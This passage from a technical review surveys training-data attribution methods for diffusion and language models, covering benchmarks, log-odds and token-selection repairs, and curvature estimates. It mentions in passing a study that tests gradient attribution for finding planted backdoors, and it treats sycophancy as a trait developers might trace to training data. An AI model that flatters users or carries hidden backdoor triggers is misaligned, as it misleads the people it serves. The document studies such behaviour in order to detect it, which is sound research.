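Park, Lai and colleagues also remove the randomness by running the image-generation process backwards from each training image, which gives the same noisy versions every time. They scale the gradient at each noise level to the same length so that no level dominates the score.

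### One picture or many

Global concept attribution looks for the training images that taught a model to draw dogs in general, by averaging the target gradient over many generated pictures. Local concept attribution looks for the training images that influenced the dog in one generated picture, using only the starting noise that produced that picture. For a generated dog that resembled a bulldog, local attribution returned bulldog-like dogs.

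To test local attribution, Park, Lai and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 synthetic images of red and blue triangles and circles, leaving out every red triangle. The model learned to draw red triangles anyway. They then checked how many of each method's top ten training images had the same shape as the generated picture, and how many had the same colour. They repeated the test with CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, after removing all the smiling men in glasses. The table gives precision at 10, averaged over the concepts in each test:

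| Method | Shapes, combinations in the data | Red triangles | Faces, combinations in the data | Smiling men in glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TRAK | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The large gaps on missing combinations are largely due to the test's design. The older methods return one list per picture, regardless of which concept the researcher is studying. Since the data contains no red triangles, each image on that list can match the shape or the colour but not both, so the average can't exceed 0.50. DAS and D-TRAK score exactly 0.50 by returning only triangles. By the same reasoning, the maximum for the faces is 0.67, which DAS also reaches.

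So the comparison mainly confirms that whole-image attribution can't isolate influence on one concept, and Park, Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods weren't designed to. Concept-TRAK's own scores are more informative. They stay high on the missing combinations, although each result comes from a single combination and about 16 generated images.

Simpler methods seem to be enough for global attribution. When Park, Lai and colleagues generated 256 faces for each concept, varied everything else and averaged the gradients, DAS and D-TRAK scored a perfect 1.00, the same as Concept-TRAK. But averaging can't separate concepts that appear together in every picture. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public text-to-image model, they generated cats and dogs in the style of graffiti or stained glass. When they averaged over 256 pictures of the same animal in the same style, DAS and D-TRAK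 had a precision of 0.925 for the style and zero for the animal. Concept-TRAK scored 0.95 for the style and 1.00 for the animal.

Similar concepts are harder to separate than subject and style. For pictures of five kinds of cat, Concept-TRAK's local precision averaged 0.48, ranging from 0.93 for domestic cats to 0.19 for jaguars. Queries about jaguars sometimes returned tigers. The 100,000 images it searched may have included fewer than ten jaguars. Park, Lai and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned about jaguars partly from animals that look like them. If so, a tiger ranked near the top could be a correct result that precision at k counts as a mistake.

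### Matching pictures with known sources

The Attribution by Customization benchmark (AbC) provides generated pictures whose sources are known. Researchers teach a model a new word from a few example images and generate pictures with that word. They then check whether an attribution method can find the examples among 100,000 other images. On a sample of 48 pictures, plain TRAK had a recall of 0.04 in its top ten results, compared with 0.955 for Concept-TRAK. Averaging over 256 pictures again nearly eliminated the difference between methods, with scores of 0.895 for DAS, 0.89 for D-TRAK and 0.91 for Concept-TRAK.

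For this benchmark, Park, Lai and colleagues froze the network and trained only the representation of the new word, so the example images never changed the weights whose gradients produce the scores. A method can do well on this test by matching a concept to pictures of it, even if it can't identify which pictures trained the network to generate images.

Much of the improvement also came from steadier gradients. The concept contrast alone raised recall from TRAK's 0.04 to only 0.261. The new training loss then raised it to 0.335, running the image-generation process backwards to 0.564, and equalising the gradient lengths to 0.955. The researchers added these changes one after another, so a different order might change how much each one appears to contribute.

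None of these tests involved retraining a model without the top-ranked images. Park, Lai and colleagues argue that the linear datamodeling score is poorly suited to concepts. Removing half of a face dataset can still leave plenty of faces with glasses, and a model may need only a few examples to draw them. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since even a barely usable text-to-image model needs about eight GPU-days and the score requires dozens of models. It is still unknown whether a model trained without the top-ranked pictures of Pikachu could draw Pikachu.

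### One attention head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) narrows both the target of attribution and the parameters used to compute influence. Concept Influence takes gradients over many parts of a language model, but this method uses only the parameters of one component, usually an attention head. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Their main example is the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Zelda Quimby" and the name "Zelda" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Quimby". Many researchers think these heads underlie in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt.

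The influence function keeps its form, but its gradients and curvature matrix cover only the chosen head's parameters. The target quantity is a probe function that measures how well the head performs its task. For induction heads, Chen, Luo and Pan use repeated blocks of random tokens. The probe function adds up how much the head's output directly raises the model's score for each token that continues the repetition. The random tokens have no subject matter, so they avoid the bias toward shared topics that a natural query would introduce.

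The method found less effective training data when the probe measured only whether the head attended to the right earlier position, and not what the head copied from there.

### Speeding up and slowing down a head

Chen, Luo and Pan tested the scores by retraining four small Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models whose training data and data order are public. Induction heads appear during a fairly short stretch of training, so the researchers scored every training sequence in that stretch. For the 14-million-parameter model, they scored about a million sequences and selected the top 100,000.

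They then deleted or duplicated the selected sequences, at most about 10% of the total. Deleting them delayed the induction heads or held back their growth, and duplicating them made the heads appear sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random sequences had little effect. The researchers found the same pattern for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. This is stronger evidence than the image benchmarks provide, because they changed the training data and observed the effect on the concept.

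But the models with deleted data and the models with duplicated data eventually reached similar induction scores. The selected sequences affected how quickly the heads formed much more than how strong they became. Chen, Luo and Pan say the deletion results confirm that the sequences are necessary for the circuit to develop. That seems too strong, because the heads formed without them.

The top-ranked sequences included XML files, code, LaTeX, database entries and strings of repeated nonsense. Repetition alone doesn't explain their effect. Chen, Luo and Pan compared them with other text matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, among other properties, and the sequences with high influence scores still worked better.

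They also had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 sequences and write programs to generate new text with the same structure. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score by 10–16% in all four models by the end of the test period. Text based on the smallest model's top sequences raised the largest model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on the largest model's own top sequences raised it only to 0.521. The improvement therefore seems to come from structure that carries over from one model to another.

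### How specific the influence is

In the smallest model, the most influential sequences for three induction heads overlapped strongly with one another, but much less with those for three other heads. Deleting or duplicating text selected for one induction head also changed the strength of the others. The method therefore seems to pick out data for induction in general rather than for a particular induction head.

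Chen, Luo and Pan also took the 100,000 top sequences for one induction head and scored them against every head in the model. Scores for most heads that don't perform induction were about a tenth as high. Some of that difference may arise because the induction probe could have a smaller gradient in those heads whatever the text. The overlap between rankings doesn't depend on gradient size, so it is the better evidence.

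Influence was only partly concentrated, with the top 10% of positively scored sequences accounting for up to half of the total positive influence. The influential sequences were spread evenly through training, even though the heads appeared suddenly. Sequences from earlier or later in training could substitute for those from the period when the heads formed. When the researchers randomly masked 95% of the sequences in that period, so that the model didn't learn from them, the induction score still rose.

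This result is consistent with influence being concentrated, because a random 5% of the data contains the same mixture of text as the whole, including some of the most influential sequences. It suggests that induction heads can develop from many different subsets of the data. A developer looking for the examples responsible for induction would find no short list whose removal prevents it.

Larger models may also compensate for a deletion. In the 160-million-parameter model, the intervention weakened some heads, including one that lost 0.26 from its induction score, while others grew stronger. An attribution target limited to that head would capture the loss but miss the gains in other heads. For a developer trying to remove an ability, the total across heads matters more than any single head's score.

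Chen, Luo and Pan looked for two kinds of side effect. In three of the models, adding influential data caused no noticeable change in general language modelling or factual recall. But in-context learning, measured by how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the beginning, rose and fell with the induction heads. They take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but allow that there could be another explanation. For example, training on repetitive text could lead other parts of the model to use the context too.

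Chen, Luo and Pan point out another drawback of restricting attribution to one component. An induction head relies on previous-token heads in earlier layers, so text that improves those heads can also help induction. But the method counts only the text's direct effect on the induction head's own parameters. Adding up influence along the whole chain would include the indirect effects, but it would also add noise and make it unclear whether a high score reflected help for the earlier head itself or an effect that passed through the induction head.

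The evidence for larger models is more limited. The researchers computed scores for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain these models because of the cost. The top sequences contained more abstract repetition, such as templates and tables of months.

### A target for behaviours without a known circuit

Mechanistic Data Attribution works best when researchers already know which component produces a behaviour. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) note that the component is often unknown for behaviours such as sycophancy. They use a simple statistical model of the behaviour in place of the component and attribute changes in that model to training examples.

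Their test case is refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From a sparse autoencoder they chose 75 features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, to predict from these features how likely the model is to begin its reply with "I can't". With X holding the feature activations for a set of test prompts and Y the log-probabilities of that opening, the weights are

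$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

The method takes one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and measures how X and Y change. The formula converts those changes into a shift in each of the 75 weights. A developer can then see which kinds of prompt an example makes the model more likely to refuse, and whether the shift comes from how the model represents the prompts or from how it responds to them.

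One example paired a refusal with a request for a story about murdering a warthog. Training on it strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as expected. It also strengthened the link between refusal and requests about religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link for questions about copyright. Some of this spillover may be an artifact of the regression, because the weights of correlated features tend to move together. The regression is also a rough model of refusal. It classified 64–70% of held-out prompts correctly, and on the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts it scored 69.6%, barely above the 68.0% it would have scored by always guessing the more common answer.

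Habibi and colleagues also used the method to flag examples that mainly affected the wrong features. After people reviewed the flagged examples and removed the ones they judged misdirected, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 84.0%. This is a difference of nine prompts out of 200 in one training run, and there was no comparison with removing random examples. Before fine-tuning, the original model had scored 85.0%, although it refused fewer of the harmful prompts.

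### Similarity search in place of influence

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a language model that routes its predictions through more than 33,000 named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) search about 11 billion chunks of training text for the ones most similar to the model's output. They don't estimate the effect of removing a training example, because they consider the inverse Hessian intractable at their scale.

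The search averages the model's internal activations over a chunk of its output. A small network converts the average into the format of a separate text-embedding model, which has already turned every training chunk into a list of numbers. The search then returns the training chunks with the closest lists as the sources. When Madsen and colleagues used training chunks as queries, the search returned the chunk itself among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search is accurate, but it doesn't test whether the results influenced the output.

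Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling the method a "scalable proxy for influence". The method also doesn't isolate one concept, even though Steerling represents its concepts separately. The query combines the named concepts with everything else in the chunk, so a search based on a flattering reply about a cat café could return other text about cafés.

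## Computing scores without losing the signal

A concept direction or a contrast between two prompts makes the target gradient more specific to the concept. But an influence score also depends on each training example's gradient and on the curvature matrix used to compare it with the target gradient. If either is inaccurate, the score can miss the text that taught the model the concept, even with the right target.

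To find where scores go wrong, researchers need to know which training texts a model learned a fact from, and with ordinary text they rarely do. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* with their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about things that don't exist, so the model could only have learned the answers from those documents.

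### A benchmark of invented facts

In one of the benchmark's two tasks, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same value for every input. Yu and colleagues added the function names and values to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and include tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The queries begin with "The output of", a phrase that none of these documents contain.

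In the other task, each fact is a rule that sends a kind of object to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. The queries use new nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and the number of facts from 25 to 100. They also made a version of the function data with one distractor per document. A distractor is a single line that copies the form of a query and ends in the correct value, but is about a different function. For a fact with N documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents that appear among a method's N highest-ranked results. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

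| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | Functions, 50 documents | 50 documents plus distractors | Rules, 50 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Gradient dot product, no curvature | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

BM25, the word-matching baseline, does well because each function has a unique name and each rule has its own property words. Sycophancy has no such identifying words, so BM25's success here is weak evidence of how it would do on a trait. The number of facts usually mattered less than the number of documents per fact. One exception was EK-FAC, whose recall with ten documents per fact fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100.

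Increasing the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 also reduces how often the model trains on each one. Without distractors, every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were 50. Each document should therefore have less influence in the larger dataset. An accurate method would still rank all 50 above unrelated text, but errors in the calculation can easily hide such small effects.

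Compression adds to those errors. TRAK normally compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976, its recall with 50 documents per fact rose from 0.07 to 0.51.

### Why the important tokens lose their signal

Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compare this with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Differentiating the two gives

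$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{nlo}} = -\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)}$$

and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{nlo}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is smaller by a factor of 1 − p. A token predicted with probability 0.99 keeps 1% of its log-odds signal, while one predicted with probability 0.2 keeps 80%. So the better the model has learned a fact from a document, the less the tokens stating that fact count toward the document's score.

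This shrinking makes sense for predicting the next training step, since another pass over a memorised sentence would teach the model almost nothing. But it misleads a developer who wants to know where the model learned the sentence's content.

In principle, the inverse curvature should undo much of the shrinking. For a single token, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the log-odds is −(1 − p) and the curvature is p(1 − p). Dividing the slope by the curvature gives −1/p, which is close to −1 for a confident prediction. In a real network, the curvature matrix combines many tokens and has to be approximated, so the cancellation is only partial. Even partial cancellation may help explain why EK-FAC does so much better than the plain dot product.

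The same factor explains why distractors harm TRAK so much. TRAK starts with log-odds gradients, then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens to approximate the cross-entropy gradient. This weight was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the documents about the functions, which the model had memorised, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, which it predicted poorly. The distractors therefore got roughly 20 to 30 times as much weight, and one of them ranked first for every query.

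Averaging over a whole document makes the problem worse. The function documents are about 250 tokens long, and only a few of those tokens state the function's value. The others have small positive or negative scores unrelated to the fact, but together they can outweigh the few that matter, an effect Yu and colleagues call dilution.

Suppose three tokens state the fact, each with a probability of 0.99 and a log-odds score of 10. Another 200 tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and a random log-odds score with a typical size of 0.2. Under cross-entropy, the three fact tokens contribute 0.3 in total, while the other tokens together typically add or subtract about 1.4. With log-odds, the fact tokens contribute 30, and the other tokens typically add or subtract about 2.8.

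### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues tested two changes. The first uses log-odds gradients for the training tokens but leaves the curvature estimate unchanged. The second scores each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens.

They illustrate both changes with the plain gradient dot product, on a model trained on the function data with distractors and 50 documents per fact. The standard calculation had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00.

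The log-odds change works somewhat better on this model than it does overall. Averaged over different numbers of documents and training runs, log-odds alone had a recall of only 0.05 on the data with distractors, while the two changes together still reached 0.99. Across all three datasets, the combination raised recall by 35 percentage points (for TrackStar) to 72 points (for the plain dot product).

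In one document about a routing rule, switching from cross-entropy to log-odds moved the highest token scores from the names of items to the words naming the correct queue. The document's rank rose from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th.

EK-FAC benefited much more than the other methods from token selection alone. With the usual cross-entropy gradients, keeping ten tokens raised its recall from 0.59 to 0.89 on the function data and from 0.06 to 0.87 with distractors. No other method got above 0.22 this way. This fits the idea that EK-FAC's curvature correction had already restored some of the signal from confident tokens.

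The repairs helped less with the routing rules. EK-FAC's recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55, and no other method exceeded 0.35. One likely reason is that "Cedar" and "Birch" appear in the documents for every rule, so a high score on those words doesn't show which rule a document teaches. Sycophancy is probably more like the rules than the functions, because flattery also consists of ordinary words that appear in other contexts.

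### From invented facts to real ones

Yu and colleagues also tested the repairs by retraining on FTRACE-TREX, the benchmark of encyclopedia facts that TRAK's developers had used. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million short examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. They removed the 11,522 examples that each method ranked highest for those facts, retrained the model eight times and compared the resulting models with ones retrained on all the data.

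| Method | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts, standard score | With log-odds | Drop on similar facts, standard score | With log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | 4.2 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 3.1 | 8.4 |

Removing every example that the benchmark lists as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 percentage points, in line with the original experiment. TRAK's fivefold improvement may be partly due to a weak starting point, because Yu and colleagues used a single model instead of the ensemble of ten in the original experiment.

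The last two columns of the table cover facts that involve the same relation as one of the 50 chosen facts, such as other people's birthplaces. Some of the highest-ranked examples teach the general pattern of an answer rather than one fact. Switching to log-odds increased the effect of EK-FAC's removals but barely made them more specific. The drop on the chosen facts rose from 2.8 to 2.9 times the drop on similar facts. For TRAK, this ratio rose from 1.9 to 3.4. Accuracy on facts about other relations changed by at most 4 points.

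So the benefit of log-odds extends beyond invented facts, at least to short factual answers. Token selection made little difference on FTRACE-TREX, raising or lowering the drop by at most six points. The examples there come from single sentences, which presumably contain less irrelevant text to discard.

It is less clear whether either change would help with a trait. All of CATT's queries have one-token answers, whereas a fawning reply can be hundreds of tokens long. The evidence in a training reply may also be spread over more than ten tokens. The best number of tokens to keep was already larger for the routing rules than for the functions. A developer working with real data would have no list of correct documents to use in choosing that number.

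CATT's models had also been trained unusually heavily on a small dataset. The function model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5% to 31.5%, and the version with distractors scored 19.7%. Such models assign very high probabilities to their training text, which makes the factor of 1 − p especially harmful. Log-odds would probably help less for a model that trained on each text only once during pretraining.

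Log-odds also restores the signal of confidently predicted tokens that have nothing to do with the concept. On FTRACE-TREX, every answer comes with the same formatting tokens, which the model predicts almost perfectly. Yu and colleagues excluded them from the loss. A developer working with chat data might have to exclude stock phrases too, but phrases such as "great question" could be part of the flattery.

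### Document length and outlier gradients

Averaging over tokens also favours short documents. The distractors in CATT are about 12 tokens long, so a few high-scoring tokens raise their average much more than in a 250-token document. When Yu and colleagues used log-odds and summed the token scores instead of averaging them, recall with distractors rose from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC and from 0.05 to 0.85 for the plain dot product.

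Adding up the scores has the opposite bias, because a longer document has more chances to collect high scores. Little of this bias would show up in CATT, since all its irrelevant documents are either about as long as the relevant ones or much shorter. In a real dataset, the sum might fill the top of the ranking with very long documents.

Outlier gradients cause a related problem. The dot product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them, so a training example with a very long gradient can rank highly for many unrelated concepts. Suppose the target gradient has a length of 1. An example whose gradient has a length of 20 and a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the target scores 2, while an example with a length of 2 and a similarity of 0.8 scores 1.6.

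Sometimes a bug causes the outlier. Yu and colleagues found that some layers of Qwen3.5 could process padding, the filler that makes sequences equally long, as if it were text. The padding could dominate the gradient and reduce the dot product's recall to chance, so they removed it before computing gradients.

Switching to log-odds reduces one source of uneven gradients. At the model's output, the log-odds gradient has a length between about 1 and 1.41 for every token, while the length of the cross-entropy gradient ranges from nearly 0 to 1.41. Outliers can still occur, because the same change at the output can correspond to very different gradients in the model's parameters.

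A more direct remedy is to scale every training gradient to the same length. In CATT's data with distractors, scaling the gradients at each checkpoint raised recall from 0.06 to 0.72 for TracIn used with log-odds on whole documents. TrackStar also scales its gradients, but it reached only 0.13 even with both repairs. Yu and colleagues suspect that TrackStar's scaling gives short documents too much weight, which token selection doesn't correct, but they haven't confirmed this.

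The scaled score measures how much of an example's effect points toward the concept, while the unscaled score also includes the size of that effect. The scaled score may be better for finding text that is specific to sycophancy but worse for predicting what happens when a text is deleted, because a text that changes the model a lot can matter even if only part of the change involves sycophancy.

A good score on a detection task doesn't show that a method has solved this problem. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested gradient attribution on finding mislabelled examples and planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour. It did no better than ranking examples by gradient length, which doesn't depend on any query or concept.

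### What better curvature estimates buy

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more accurate curvature matrix leads to better attribution. They trained networks on 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits, keeping the models small enough to compute the full Hessian. They then replaced it step by step with the approximations that larger models require, and measured how well each version predicted the results of about 5,000 retraining runs per setting.

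More accurate matrices generally gave higher linear datamodeling scores (LDS). The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by a version that ignores connections between layers, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The differences shrank as training approached convergence.

The largest errors in the matrix did not always cause the largest losses in attribution quality. In an eight-layer network trained for ten passes over the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused 3.5% of the total curvature error but 72% of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 passes, the same replacement caused 5% of the drop, while ignoring connections between layers caused 47% and going from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused 39%.

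K-FAC treats a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs. Hong and colleagues point out that K-FAC therefore can't represent input patterns that produce both strong activations and large errors. A rare concept could be one of these patterns. EK-FAC only partly corrects this, because it keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, a method that starts with EK-FAC's estimate and improves it step by step. Each step checks the estimate against the Gauss–Newton matrix on a sample of the training data and corrects the remaining error. EK-FAC also guides the corrections, so ASTRA needs a few hundred steps where earlier iterative methods could need thousands.

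ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting tested. On the image classifier ResNet-9, ASTRA averaged over several models reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. This case probably favours ASTRA, because EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, which ResNet-9 uses.

Much of the benefit came from directions with low curvature, where the rest of the training data barely constrains the model. When Wang and colleagues kept only the high-curvature directions, the LDS fell substantially. Damping mainly affects the low-curvature directions. With a damping constant of 0.01, the inverse of a curvature of 10 hardly changes, but the inverse of a curvature of 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 91. Stopping an iterative method early has roughly the same effect. If influence specific to one concept lies mostly in the low-curvature directions, heavy damping would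 remove the signal the developer is looking for.

Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy and speed of several methods on language models. They trained three pretrained models on 512 short sequences for 16 steps, then repeated the training with each of 50 sequences removed in turn. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the actual changes in loss, and gives in brackets the time needed to score 64 queries.

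| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 (1,265 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, compressed | 0.76 (28 s) | 0.64 (103 s) | 0.63 (170 s) |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (447 s) | 0.40 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 (15 s) | 0.42 (50 s) | 0.30 (126 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 s) | 0.33 (289 s) | 0.37 (368 s) |

AdamW-influence follows an example's effect through the later training steps, including how the AdamW optimizer adjusts the size of each parameter's update. It was faster and more accurate than full EK-FAC on the two larger models. However, training lasted only sixteen steps, and the influence function's formula assumes that training has converged. EK-FAC might compare better after longer training, when AdamW-influence would also need more time and storage to follow every step.

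Compression had little effect on EK-FAC's accuracy for the two smaller models. For OLMo, it lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.30 but made the calculation 27 times faster.

Developers can also save time by collecting the curvature statistics during training. Nautiyal did this while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model. It slowed training by 2.6%, compared with 10.7% for the fastest configuration of LogIX, an existing tool. At 6.9 billion parameters, the slowdowns were 11.3% and 27.0%, respectively. In a separate test on a much smaller model, correcting for curvature raised the LDS from 0.586 to 0.641.

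In CATT's EK-FAC runs, scoring the documents took more work than estimating the curvature. For 5,000 documents, Yu and colleagues took about 39 hours on one A100 GPU to compute EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores with both losses. TRAK took 2.7 hours, and BM25 took seconds on a CPU.

Better curvature estimates seem to matter most when the concept is hard to recognise from a few distinctive tokens. On the invented functions, the plain dot product with both repairs matched EK-FAC, even though it uses no curvature. On the routing rules, its recall was 0.31, compared with 0.55 for EK-FAC. On FTRACE-TREX, removing the examples it ranked highest lowered accuracy by 23 points, half the drop from removing EK-FAC's highest-ranked examples.

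## Checking whether the top-ranked examples contain the concept

Outside a benchmark of invented facts, the natural way to check a ranking is to read the top k examples and count how many contain the concept. The fraction that do is called precision at k. Researchers first did this with facts, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a sentence states a given fact.

### Tracing facts through ordinary text

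In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the encyclopedia benchmark that later work on TRAK and log-odds reused. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on fill-in-the-blank sentences and tested which methods could find the sentences stating a given fact. To save compute, they ranked only a few hundred candidates per fact. BM25 scored 0.78 on the ranking measure that Park and colleagues later used, where 1 is perfect. TracIn scored 0.49 on the fine-tuned model and 0.62 on the model before fine-tuning.

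BM25 benefits from word overlap between the query and the training examples. A sentence saying that Obama was born in Hawaii has to name both Obama and Hawaii, and so does the query. To reduce this overlap, Akyürek and colleagues made a second dataset of invented entities with four names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The ranking reversed on this dataset, where TracIn had a precision at 10 of 99.5%, against 52% for BM25. The reduced overlap may not fully explain the reversal, because the invented facts were also entirely new to the model, while it may have partly learned some of the real ones in pretraining.

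Short candidate lists made attribution look better than it was. TRAK scored 0.40 on the same kind of measure when Chang and colleagues gave it about 300 wrong candidates per fact, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences. They blame the low score mainly on TRAK's unscaled gradients and on its correction of its log-odds gradients, which it applies once per passage instead of once per token.

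For moderately common facts, close to 40% of the top ten passages returned by their own method, TrackStar, stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names in it. One query asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. That passage could still have helped, since a model that knows nothing about Shumye might guess Addis Ababa from an Ethiopian name. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics, and it is harder to see how that could have helped.

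Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple maths problems in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For the maths problems, the figures were 7% and zero, although other documents among the 5 million contained many of the intermediate steps.

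The top documents for the maths problems often explained the method rather than giving the answer. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 included code or a formula for calculating it in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A check for the answer alone would count all of these documents as mistakes.

None of these three studies trained a model without the sentences that state the fact. When a high-ranking passage doesn't state it, their results don't show whether the method made a mistake or the model learned from that passage.

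### A test that splits the data first

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a more controlled test:

1. Split the training corpus into sentences that have a chosen property and a base corpus of sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another, from the same starting parameters, on the base corpus alone.
3. Give both models the same queries, and keep only those that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
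4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on each remaining query, and count how many of the top ten come from the split-off set.

Step 3 gives some assurance that the split-off sentences contain something for attribution to find. If the filtered model can already answer a query, those sentences weren't needed for it. The test also assumes that a filter can recognise the property and that the model learns it from particular examples rather than from combining many unrelated ones.

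They trained GPT-2-type models, with up to 356 million parameters, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Most of the queries were minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a word or two, only one of which is grammatical. Many came from BLiMP, a standard collection of such pairs. The table gives the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, where guessing would score 50%:

| Property | Minimal pair (the second is wrong) | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Queries kept |
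|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 |
| Negative polarity items, words like "anymore" that usually need a negation or question | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 |
| Wh-islands, which here keep "which" next to its noun | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 |
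| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 |

Facts were harder to remove. For every fact the full model knew, Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences that named both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. The models had to choose the right answer from an average of 32 options, in three different wordings. Among facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on general text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

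These small drops are the net result of larger changes in both directions. The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 facts and gained 158. The gains include the capital of the Czech Republic, where "Prague" no longer competed with "Warsaw". Competition between answers probably doesn't explain all 158 gains, because the two models were trained on their data in different orders, and ordinary variation between runs would flip some answers each way.

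The same variation must account for some of the 261 losses, and those queries passed the screening by luck. Reflexives have this problem too, with 354 queries lost and 103 gained. For existential "there", the model lost 69 queries and gained only one, so nearly all of those 69 should depend on the removed sentences.

### Subtracting influence on the wrong answer

Many training sentences could make "The boy hurt himself" more likely without teaching anything about reflexives. A story about an injured boy would do it. But that story should make "The boy hurt herself" more likely by a similar amount, so Sindlinger and colleagues subtract one influence from the other:

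$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^{+}) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^{-})$$

Here s⁺ is the correct sentence, s⁻ is the wrong one, and each term is the influence of the training sentence z on the log-probability of s⁺ or s⁻. The subtraction should leave mostly the influence on the word that differs between the two.

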